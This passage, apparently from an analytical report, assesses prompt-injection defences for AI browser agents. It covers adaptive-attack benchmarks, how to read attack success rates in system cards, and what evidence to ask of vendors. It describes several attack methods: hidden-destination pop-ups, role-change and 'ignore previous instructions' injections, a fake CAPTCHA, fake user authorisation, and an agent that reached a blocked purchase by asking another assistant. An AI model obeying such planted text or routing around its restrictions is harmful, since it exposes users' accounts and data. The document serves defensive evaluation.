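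Most of the twelve defences had reported attack success rates near zero. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and human red-teamers reached 100%. The defences that failed worked in different ways. Spotlighting marks untrusted text to help the model tell it apart, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. Attackers beat both more than 95% of the time. They also beat two detectors, PromptGuard and Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, 96% of the time. All twelve were model-level safeguards, so these results don't measure how well rules outside the model would work.

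Adapting an attack sometimes takes little effort. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Attention Tracker, a detector that perfectly separated attacks from harmless text on standard benchmarks. On another dataset, it missed 69% of attacks. When attackers adapted their attacks using only separator tokens, which mark breaks in text, it missed all of them.

Most of this earlier work used text. To find out whether safeguards that inspect screenshots or proposed actions would do better, Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark of 360 pages in November 2026. Each page shows a pop-up over an ordinary website such as Booking, Walmart or the BBC. The pop-up asks the visitor to do something familiar, such as log in again or prove they are human. Its button leads to a fake sign-in page, a request for permissions or a malicious download, but the button's destination address appears only in the page's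 code. The researchers ran everything on local copies, with harmless files and invented credentials.

They tested two agents, both using Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model. One worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. An attack counted as successful only if the agent typed into the fake sign-in page, granted the permission or requested the file before the safeguard intervened.

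In the static test, every safeguard faced the same pop-ups. In the adaptive test, a language model received a description of the safeguard and could try up to ten versions of each page. After each failure, it saw the safeguard's report or the agent's response, then rewrote the pop-up's text and changed its appearance. It could not change the user's task or the button's destination, or inspect the safeguard's model. The table shows the share of 540 runs in which the attack succeeded, for some of the safeguards.

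| Safeguard | What it does | Agent with a list of page elements: fixed → adapted | Agent with screenshots only: fixed → adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3% (fixed only) | 92.0% (fixed only) |
| SnapGuard | Looks for signs of injection in the screenshot | 15.9% → 80.6% | 24.3% → 78.3% |
| DeAction | Compares each proposed action with the user's task | 70.4% → 74.1% | 60.9% → 88.3% |
| In-Context Defense | Gives the agent worked examples of caution | 90.9% → 95.2% | 36.9% → 69.8% |
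| WARD-2B | Classifies the page, given the user's task | 87.0% → 92.0% | 91.5% → 96.1% |
| Warning from VPI-Bench | Tells the agent to disregard injections | 89.4% → 96.7% | 96.5% → 99.1% |

Across all the safeguards, adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both agents. That figure exaggerates the effect of adaptation, because most of the safeguards had already failed against a new set of fixed pages that nobody had designed to beat any of them. Several safeguards had almost completely stopped an older set of pop-ups that stated the malicious request openly.

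SnapGuard is the clearest case of a safeguard that looked good until the attacker adapted. Nearly all its alarms on the fixed pages came from a check on image complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots often set off. So it was stopping attacks largely because of the page's layout. The adaptive attacker could change the page's background, an obvious way around such a check.

Zhang and colleagues also tried something much like a patch by retraining WARD-2B on their attack pages. The success rate of those attacks fell to zero on both agents, but false alarms on harmless versions of the same pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and 76.7% for the other. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The zero success rate also applies only to a fixed set of pages, so it does not show how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who adapted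 to it.

An attacker may not need to test an attack on the target first. The researchers tried successful attack pages, unchanged, on agents using two other models with the same safeguards. The attacks worked in 84% to 95% of runs, depending on the model and the type of agent. However, these were research safeguards protecting fairly small models, and the experiment did not include Comet, Atlas or Claude in Chrome.

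In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of stronger models, using 1,024 tasks from BrowseSafe++, each paired with an injection. As written, these injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on which of seven models acted as the agent. The researchers then allowed up to 64 attack attempts per task. After each failure, one model examined the agent's record to work out why the injection had failed, and another rewrote it or moved it elsewhere on the page.

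The attackers now succeeded on 30.66% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and 78.81% to 95.41% against the other five models. Some of that increase comes from having more tries. Attacks that had to change something, such as the user's files or messages, succeeded on 7.90% of the relevant tasks against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5, compared with 40.57% and 81.43% for attacks that only had to corrupt the answer.

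The researchers also placed their own page detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, in front of an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It blocked 94.53% of the pages with the original injections, which would be a strong result in a static test, but attackers given 64 attempts still reached their goal on 84.18% of tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. After eight attempts, the figures were 60.35% and 78.91%, so the detector helped more against attackers who gave up early. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

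### Other page formats and newer attacks

A detector can do well in the setting where its developers tested it and much worse in another. Chen and colleagues gave models the same pages as HTML, as an accessibility tree, as Markdown (plain text with light formatting) and as screenshots, after checking that the injection appeared in each. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score was 78.43 on its best text format and 37.53 on screenshots. GPT-OSS 20B detected 73.70% of attacks in its best text format. Counting a warning in any of the three text formats raised this to 87.68%, because the model detected some attacks in one format that it missed in another.

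The format also affected which attacks the models missed. In Markdown, detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for several indirect methods, such as giving the agent a new role, but by only about 4 points for injections that openly told it to ignore previous instructions. A browser maker could therefore weaken a detector just by changing how the browser presents pages to it.

Attacks also change over time. The researchers dated 30,552 distinct injections from live websites and labelled each by its method, its position on the page and its goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these by the end of 2025, and 614 by late September 2026. The share of injections that give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

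A test collection frozen at the end of 2025 would lack 133 of the combinations that appeared later. A new combination is not necessarily harder to catch, and the counts do not show that any detector got worse. Testers could measure directly how quickly a detector's protection declines by using the dates to train it on older attacks and test it on newer ones.

### Trusting a rule because of its design

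Someone might object that a system-level safeguard doesn't need a long record of attacks. If the agent cannot reach the user's accounts, no wording on a web page will make it send their email. An expert can establish this by examining the software, without trying thousands of injections.

Narisetty and colleagues tested part of this idea in June 2026 with Progent, which checks an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model, and worked on banking, Slack and office tasks from AgentDojo. Across three runs of the experiment, the benchmark's standard attack succeeded in an average of 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it.

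They then wrote an attack by hand against the language model that writes and updates Progent's rules. The injection described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, to try to make the model loosen the rules and allow it. The attack succeeded 2.6% of the time on average, no better than the standard attack.

That is encouraging, but the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise made the injection less forceful, so the agent was less likely to obey it. They used only one attack template, did not optimise it automatically, and did not try an attack that used only actions the rules already allowed. They included only eight user tasks from each of the three areas.

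The averages also include the office attacks, which never worked on the agent, even without Progent. If those are excluded, the average success rate is about 39% without Progent, 6% with it and 4% under the adapted attack. On banking tasks, the adapted attack succeeded more often than the standard one (3.7% against 1.9%), though with numbers this small the difference may be chance.

Under the standard attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, and the protected runs needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model. The study has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building its own tools on the same principle. However, Progent's developers had found similar attack success rates, of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, when they ran their own adaptive attacks with a stronger model.

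The design's logic supports the objection better than this experiment does. Narisetty and colleagues compare such safeguards to a reference monitor, a 1970s idea for software that checks every access against a policy. Nothing may bypass the monitor, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for someone to verify. A rule that meets all three requirements can earn trust for the actions it covers, and it would be unreasonable to wait for years of failed attacks before trusting it.

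But the software has to work as designed. Perplexity's rule against opening local files was sound, but researchers twice got around the filter that enforced it. With Progent, a model may write the rules, which makes them harder to verify. Outsiders therefore still need to attack the implementation, although they can look for ways around the check without trying every wording. A well-designed rule that nobody has attacked is not battle-tested, so a company that relies on this kind of argument should present it as a claim about the design.

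### Testing by the developer

A company may be able to attack its own product harder than any outsider could. OpenAI's automated attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, while the attacker that Zhang and colleagues used had ten tries and no access to the safeguard's inner workings.

Access to a system does not ensure a hard test, though. The developers of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had full access to their own systems, and most reported attack success rates near zero, but those results did not hold when others attacked. Developers may also concentrate on the wrong part of the product. For instance, training the model would not have revealed ClaudeBleed.

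Some developers publish results that count against them. BrowseSafe++, a paper mostly by Perplexity researchers, reports how often attackers still beat an agent protected by the researchers' own detector. It also describes the number of attempts and the method, so others can judge how demanding the test was. When a company publishes that much, its tests deserve considerable weight. If it announces only that it has tested thoroughly, it may have made the product safer, but users have to take its word for how much.

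### Long use without a known incident

If many people use an agentic browser for a year and nobody reports a theft, that should count for something. How much it counts depends on how likely we would be to hear of an incident if the safeguard were weak. Let a be the probability that someone mounts an attack good enough to beat a weak safeguard during that year, and d the probability that the public then learns of it. Treating this as a single chance of an incident,

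P(no known incident | weak safeguard) = 1 − ad

A strong safeguard, meaning one that stops every attack, is certain to have a quiet year. If a is 0.2 and d is 0.25, which are invented numbers, a weak safeguard has a 95% chance of one. A quiet year would then raise the probability that the safeguard is strong from 50% to only about 51%. If a and d were both 0.9, it would raise that probability from 50% to about 84%.

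*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence about how often skilled attacks occur. The study searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and the like. Among 1.2 billion web addresses, it confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in a million. Results from two services that scan internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections.

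Few of these would have tested a browser's defences seriously. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was an instruction to return random numbers. Many seemed intended to disrupt crawlers, protect personal or copyrighted material, or expose bots. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, nine of them aimed at the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, the models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 runs. A browser agent with tools might behave differently.

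Among the injected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection then, months before Perplexity launched Comet. Whoever wrote those injections was presumably not trying to get past the safeguards in Comet, Atlas or Claude in Chrome.

Attackers may have become more active since then. Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google study of Common Crawl data that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. They also cite a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, on dynamic and disguised injections in its own monitoring data. Both reports are evidence that attackers are trying new methods, but neither estimates how common injections are across the web, so they don't show how often a typical user encounters one.

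Chen and colleagues started from pages that a deployed browser agent had read. Their benchmark includes 5,342 injections from shared documents and 651 from email, which a public archive mostly doesn't cover. So a browser agent encounters injections that a search of the public web would miss. Most of the injections they collected were unsophisticated, judging by how rarely they worked as written. But the researchers found them with a classifier and a list of typical phrases, so the attacks best at avoiding detection are probably missing.

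Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their search, which could miss disguised wording, injections in other languages, text inside images and anything behind a login. A malicious site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and send everyone else a clean page. A careful attacker would have good reason to use these methods.

Victims may not notice an attack either. In LayerX's demonstration, Claude deleted the message it had sent to the attacker. Even someone who later discovers an account takeover may not connect it with a page the agent read weeks before.

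A quiet year is therefore modest evidence that crude, copied injections are not causing widespread and obvious harm, which is useful to ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence about skilled attackers who target a particular company or person. The evidence would be stronger if such attackers were clearly trying, and if browser makers searched their records for successful attacks and published the results.

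## How to read a published attack success rate

A developer that attacks its own agent usually publishes the result as an attack success rate. Two almost equal rates can describe very different results. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that planted instructions succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against its model Claude Opus 5 when the model was writing code, and in 0.54% when it was operating a computer through the screen. Both tests allowed the attacker 200 attempts at each scenario. The coding attacks worked at least once in 13 of 40 scenarios, while all the successful computer-use attacks were in one of 14 scenarios.

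These figures come from the model's system card, in which the developer describes how it tested the model. An attacker who kept trying could succeed in about a third of the coding scenarios, compared with one in fourteen of the others, although the two settings look equally safe from the percentages alone.

### What the percentage leaves out

The rate per attempt estimates how likely the next attack is to work, while the rate per scenario estimates how many kinds of task a persistent attacker can break. The choice of rate can change how two models compare. In Anthropic's browser tests without added safeguards, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference. But the two models were close when counted by scenario, with at least one attack succeeding in 11 of 129 scenarios on Opus and 9 on Sonnet.

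A success rate per scenario means little without the number of attempts, since more attempts can only raise it. It also matters what the attacker could learn between attempts. Anthropic's coding and computer-use tests both used Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. For computer use, Shade refined its attacks directly on the test cases. For coding, it refined them on earlier models, and Anthropic then ran the attacks on the new ones. Both tests appear under the heading of adaptive attackers, although Shade did not adapt to Opus 5 in the coding test.

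Anthropic describes its tests as deliberately permissive, arguing that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting and that each extra attempt makes detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for an agent hidden inside a company's network but less reassuring for a browser extension, because an attacker can install it and practice attacks on their own account before approaching a victim.

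An attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. A test that counts corrupted answers will usually give a higher rate than one that counts only harmful actions, as it did for Chen and colleagues. The method used to judge whether each attack worked can also affect the rate. In its 2025 browser tests, Anthropic used another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which sometimes counted failed attacks as successes but missed almost no real ones. In 2026, Anthropic used a program that checks the test environment for the result of the attack.

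The exact configuration can matter more than the model. In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on computer use with and without extended thinking, a setting that lets the model reason at length before it acts. With extended thinking on, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts per scenario, even without added safeguards. With extended thinking off, the success rate within 200 attempts was 28.6%, and safeguards reduced it only to 14.3%.

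Finally, a low attack success rate is good news only if the agent still does its job, since an agent that refuses every task would have a rate of zero. Readers also need to know how many ordinary tasks the safeguards blocked. Anthropic did not report that number with its browser results in either November 2025 or July 2026.

### Claude in Chrome in November 2025

When Anthropic opened Claude in Chrome to all Max subscribers, it published attack success rates for four models. It tested each model in three setups: on its own, with the safeguards from the August launch, and with the improved safeguards it was then releasing.

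| Model | Model alone | With the August safeguards | With the improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The attacker was a program that tried and combined techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The 1.4% is the share of attacks encountered by the agent that worked, not the chance that at least one of the 100 attempts succeeds. Models find their way around websites differently, and one that navigates poorly may never open the page with the planted text. If Anthropic had divided by all the attacks it planted, that model would have looked safer only because it didn't reach some of them.

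Each rate is based on roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so 1.4% represents about 30 to 45 successful attacks. Anthropic does not report how these were distributed across environments. Nearly all of them could have come from one badly exposed environment, or every attempt could have had an independent 1.4% chance of success. In the second case, the attacker would have succeeded in about three-quarters of the environments within 100 tries. Some of the successes may also have been grading errors, which matter more when there are so few real successes.

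The August safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's attack success rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance with samples of this size. They did somewhat better with the two Sonnet models, stopping a little over a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but overlap is one likely reason. If the old classifier mostly caught obvious injections, it added little to a model that already ignored them. Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was nearly as vulnerable as the Sonnets and the old safeguards hardly helped it either. The choice of attacker probably mattered too. Anthropic built it from techniques known to be effective, which would tend to leave out the attacks that the old safeguards stopped.

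The improved safeguards, which included a new system prompt and a better classifier, made far more difference than the choice of model. Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards let through 2.0% of attacks, while the stronger Opus 4.5 with the old ones let through 7.6%, so judging the extension by its model alone would have ranked these two setups in the wrong order.

Anthropic's August announcement also gave rates from before and after the company added safeguards, but for a different set of attacks. Subtracting November's figures from August's would mix changes in the product with changes in the test. The fair comparison is within the November table, where the launch safeguards and the improved ones faced the same kind of attacker.

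### What happens when the attacker tries again

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Results for Opus 4.5 show how far real attempts can depart from this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The benchmark covers agents that use tools. Its attacks came from a public contest in which thousands of skilled people tried to break AI agents, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several models. Some writers have since attributed these figures to the wrong test. Narisetty and colleagues, for example, present them as results from Shade in coding environments. Anthropic's system card gives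 quite different coding results for Opus 4.5: 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200 with extended thinking, or 0.7% and 17.5% without it.

The table compares the measured rates with two simple calculations. The first assumes that every attempt has an independent 4.7% chance of success. The second assumes that each attempt has about a 7.5% chance in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, which also averages 4.7%.

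| Attempts | Measured | Same chance everywhere | Some scenarios weak, others safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The second calculation fits almost perfectly, but other mixtures would fit about as well, and three numbers aren't enough to tell which is right. The average rate probably hides large differences between scenarios. Someone whose work resembles a weak scenario faces more risk than the 4.7% average. In this illustration, an attacker with ten tries would succeed there more than half the time. Someone whose work resembles a resistant scenario faces less risk, at least from these attacks. However, the contestants didn't write them for Opus 4.5, and someone who worked on that model directly might succeed in the resistant scenarios too.

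Repeated attempts raise the success rate, but less than Narisetty and colleagues suggest when they write that such a defence has a failure probability that "climbs toward certainty under repetition". By the hundredth attempt, the measured rate was 36 percentage points below what independent attempts would give. The gap is larger in the coding results. If each attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 200 tries about three-quarters of the time, but the measured rate was 17.5%.

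### What 1.4% amounts to

The same formula gives a sense of scale for Claude in Chrome. If an agent meets 50 attacks, each with an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.986^50 ≈ 0.51

or slightly worse than a coin toss for the user. At the old safeguards' 7.6%, it would be 98%. So the improvement was valuable, and the remaining risk was still too high for anyone who expects determined attackers. Anthropic itself wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

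Assuming independence is reasonable if the 50 attacks come from unrelated attackers on different websites. If one attacker keeps trying the same weak or resistant spot, the average chance of at least one success will usually be lower than if the attacks were independent, for the reason the Gray Swan figures illustrate. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise that chance again.

The 51% figure also applies to fifty attacks, not fifty web pages, so it doesn't estimate an ordinary user's risk in a week of browsing. Every attack in Anthropic's test used techniques chosen because they work, whereas the injections Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web were rare and mostly crude. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes a similar point about OpenAI's rates, which measure attempts in a test environment, not the probability of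 a breach in real use.

Even a low success rate can be enough for attackers who don't need any particular victim. Suppose an attacker puts an injection on a popular page, and 1,000 people ask their agents to read it. If the injection is as effective as the average one in Anthropic's test, with a success rate of 1.4%, the attacker can expect about 14 successes. The actual number might be zero if the safeguards detect that injection every time, or far more than 14 if they consistently miss it.

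### What zero successes can show

Suppose a tester runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. The true rate could still be above zero. To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with the result, set the chance of seeing no successes to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

If no attacks succeed in a test, the highest true success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of trials. A test of 300 trials with no successes therefore rules out rates above about 1%, but not lower ones.

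Anthropic's July 2026 browser tests produced a zero of this kind. The tests covered 129 environments kept out of the model's training, with attacks by professional red-teamers and ten attempts at each. Anthropic ran them in Cowork, the application that now also handles conversations from the Chrome extension. It compared Opus 5 alone with Opus 5 in "auto mode", which scans what the agent reads for injected instructions and uses a classifier to block dangerous actions. Attackers succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios against the model alone and in none with auto mode on.

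The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* makes a claim in its headline that the result can't support. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will meet, the share of scenarios that an attacker could break in ten tries might still be as high as 2.3%. Ten attempts at one scenario are not independent trials, so it would be wrong to calculate this limit from all 1,290 attempts, which gives 0.23%. In the runs without safeguards, about 48 attacks succeeded, all in the same 11 scenarios, where attacks worked more than four times in ten.

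Anthropic selected the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, and a new kind of attack could fall outside them. The system card describes attackers who refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but it does not specify whether the red-teamers also practised against auto mode. If they did not, the zero attack success rate is closer to the result of a static test of the safeguards, however skilled the attackers were.

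Within those limits, it is still a good result. Auto mode also cut the number of broken scenarios from 81 to one for the older Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, and from 71 to zero for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. These are large drops on the same set of scenarios, and they don't depend on a fraction of a percentage point. But they apply only to auto mode. Cowork always scans what the agent reads, and Anthropic turned this scanning off to measure the bare model, so neither column in the card gives the rate for a user who has the scanning but not the action classifier.

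An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the test has become too easy. After Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a rate of zero on computer use in November 2025, Anthropic concluded that it needed stronger attacks. It later retired the Gray Swan tool-use benchmark because its recent models scored too well for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them.

### The newest system cards and contest results

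The July browser figures can't be compared with those from November 2025, because the newer test used professionally written attacks, made sure the agent always saw them, and changed the number of attempts and the grading method. Attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 without safeguards in the newer test and 8.0% against Opus 4.5 in the older one, but that difference doesn't show that Claude got worse. Nor does auto mode's zero measure progress from the earlier 1.4%.

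Anthropic has also released newer models since July, and an attack success rate for Opus 5 does not cover them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test, but the summary also warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The company released two more models on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

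OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, a change that looks modest when the results are given as resistance rates. But the attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI also used in training, so the test may favour a model that has learned that attacker's patterns. The card also gives no separate injection rate for browsing.

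Google is harder to assess. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents earlier in 2026 and found no published injection results for the Gemini 3 models. Google's design for Chrome may work well, but those documents contain no attack success rate for comparing it with Claude in Chrome.

The closest thing to a common measure comes from another contest, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. Contestants looked for injections that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money. Gray Swan then turned successful attacks into a benchmark that developers can run on new models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from different editions of it.

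| Test | What the rate counts | Results | What it can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts | Opus 5 with extended thinking: 11 of 129 without safeguards, 0 of 129 with auto mode | Other Claude models in the same test |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 attacks, in Anthropic's card | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | Opus 5: 2.0%; Meta's Muse Spark: 16.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% | Most other models in the same chart |
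| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks, in OpenAI's card | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | Each other |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red test | Share of attacks that succeeded | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | Other OpenAI models in the same test |

GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 20.0% in one edition of the Gray Swan benchmark and 27.0% in the other, possibly because OpenAI's edition includes attacks from a later round. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different editions, so they don't show that Astra is about four times as vulnerable. Compared with Sol's rate in the same edition, Astra's was about a third and Opus 5's was a tenth. This suggests that Opus 5 is more robust against this kind of attack, but the comparison is rough because the added attacks might work better against one model than the other.

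Anthropic's comparison with its competitors is fairer than a company's own chart usually is, because it tested Claude without additional safeguards, while the other companies' models ran through their public services, which may have had some. Anthropic also cautions that the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable, because contestants had practised on that model. Opus 5's score of 2.0% calls for similar caution, because the contest took place months before Opus 5 came out. Nobody could have practised on it, so the score measures how well attacks developed against other models transfer to it. Anthropic had previously reported results from a live contest in which participants attacked its latest model directly, but in July it was still setting up the one for Opus 5.

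The attacks in both editions cover coding, computer use and tool use. Neither edition tests a browser product, so the results are evidence about the models that go into such products.

Even within one company, the ranking of models depends on the test. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded most often against Sol, at 3.77%, and least often against Luna, at 2.94%. The order reverses in the Gray Swan benchmark, where the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. OpenAI also ran a browsing task that it had repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour. In this task, the agent could find a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol followed them in 52% of runs, and Astra in none.

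## What evidence to ask for before relying on a safeguard

Most people who write about agentic browsers, or advise others on using them, can't test the safeguards by attacking the products, so they have to judge them from public documents such as announcements, system cards and researchers' reports. By asking the right questions, they can usually work out how far to trust a claim, or at least what the company has left unanswered.

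### Pinning down the claim

The first step is to write the claim in a form that a test could contradict. For example, "Chrome asks the user before its agent opens a bank's website" would be refuted by a single visit where Chrome didn't ask. A claim like "This browser is hardened against prompt injection" can't be tested this way, because the browser's maker could still say it after any number of successful attacks.

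A good claim names the product and version, the mode the user must be in, and the action the safeguard prevents or makes less likely. System cards name the model, release notes often give the software version, and help pages describe the default mode. Without these details, users can't tell whether the evidence applies to their product.

### Who attacked it, and what they knew

The best evidence is a published test by outsiders who knew how the safeguard worked, including their method, number of attempts and failures. Such tests can be found in academic papers, contest results and security firms' reports. Without one, the safeguard may still be good, but users have only the developer's word that it works.

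It also helps to know whether people or software carried out the attacks. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. A month later, OpenAI said its automated attacker had found strategies that its human red-teamers had missed, so a thorough test would use both people and software.

An outside audit can be less reassuring than it sounds. Before Comet's launch, Trail of Bits mapped how the assistant's tools could move data between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, then built web pages to exploit those routes. Two of these pages deceived the agent. One was disguised as a CAPTCHA, a test that a visitor is human, and stated that anything the agent copied into it would be discarded. The other contained a fake message from the user authorising the agent to share personal information with the attacker's site.

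Anyone told that a product has passed an audit should ask which version the auditors attacked, what they found and whether they checked the repairs. Perplexity could truthfully have advertised Comet as independently audited, even though the auditors had managed to steal email from it and their published account describes no retest.

### Whether the original reporter tried again

After a patch, the evidence to ask for is a dated retest by the people who reported the flaw, including the variants they tried. Researchers usually put this in a timeline at the end of their report. The report itself is a better source than news coverage because researchers sometimes add corrections later, as Brave did to its report on its first attack on Comet. If nobody outside the company has retested the patch, the company's statement that the flaw is fixed has not been independently confirmed.

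An entry in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities also helps, because users can check their own version against it. A flaw that Unit 42 found in Chrome's Gemini panel is listed as CVE-2026-0628. Unit 42 says it helped with the repair and that Google released a fix in early January 2026, before the details became public.

### What the bug bounty pays for

A bug bounty rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. A useful one explicitly covers prompt injection against the browser agent and pays enough for skilled people to keep looking. Companies publish the terms, and researchers sometimes publish what they earned.

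OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty in March for safety problems that may not count as conventional security flaws. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, but it excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reported that the programme covered Atlas and Codex and could pay up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, for a severe problem that can be reproduced consistently. Google's maximum bounty for Chrome's agent is $20,000.

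OpenAI accepts a report of a prompt injection only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Some threshold is reasonable because the company has to be able to reproduce the attack, but this one excludes an injection that works one time in ten, which could still affect many people on a popular page. Even if OpenAI never paid a reward for prompt injection, that would reveal little about attacks below the threshold.

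Past bounty payments show what a company takes seriously. Google paid $10,000 for the flaw sudi describes in *RCE in Google Antigravity*, but Antigravity is a coding tool that comes with a browser, so the payment doesn't show that anyone has tested Chrome's agent hard. Ideally, a company would publish how many reports it received, how many it accepted and what it paid for each kind. If a bounty program has no known payments, the product may be strong, or few people may have attacked it.

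### Whether the company publishes its failures

A company's claims about its safeguards are more credible when it also publishes their failures, which readers can look for in system cards and security advisories. A company may report some failures more openly than others. Anthropic's system cards report how often attacks on its models succeed, but in July The Hacker News could find no advisory about Manifold's findings.

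Some failures never appear on a company's list of known vulnerabilities because the company doesn't regard them as failures. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that some of the companies whose browsers Zenity attacked issued patches, while others called the behaviour intended. Behaviour that a company considers intended gets no patch or advisory, so an empty list is reassuring only if the company would have listed a successful prompt injection.

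### What limits the damage

It helps to ask what the agent could do after an injection has worked. A good answer lists the accounts the agent can't reach and the actions that ordinary software blocks. Permission guides and administrators' manuals are more useful for this than launch announcements. If a company documents no such limits, it is safest to assume that the agent can do whatever the user can do in that browser.

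An agent's access to a user's accounts may depend on a setting. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Gemini Spark, a Google agent, can work either in the user's own Chrome or in a separate remote browser. In the user's own Chrome, it can access every site the user is signed in to and, with permission, sign in to others with saved passwords.

It also matters whether a safeguard blocks an outcome or only one way of reaching it. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes a Zenity attack in which planted text led Atlas to fill a shopping cart on Amazon and change the delivery address. A restriction kept Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so the agent asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. The attacker still received the goods, even though the restriction worked as designed. A spending limit on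 the card would have applied to either way of ordering.

### When the evidence expires

A successful test loses value when something it depended on changes, such as the model, the default mode or the way the browser presents pages. But a newer version number is no reason to think a demonstrated flaw is gone, as Manifold's retest of Claude in Chrome showed.

Evidence about one product also doesn't apply to the product that replaces it. People who used Atlas may now use Codex, which has a built-in browser and, since May 2026, a Chrome extension. According to Mint's *You can now control Google Chrome with OpenAI's Codex*, the extension has its own confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites, and by default it asks before using a new site. Tests of Atlas's safeguards did not cover any of these.

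In October 2026, Forever Security published research on the browsers built into five coding assistants. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes three rules that an ordinary browser enforces. A web page can't run commands on the computer, a local file can't read the user's other files, and only the browser can write the address bar. The makers had relaxed restrictions in their browsers so that the AI could preview a project or read a tab, and each product failed to enforce one of the rules.

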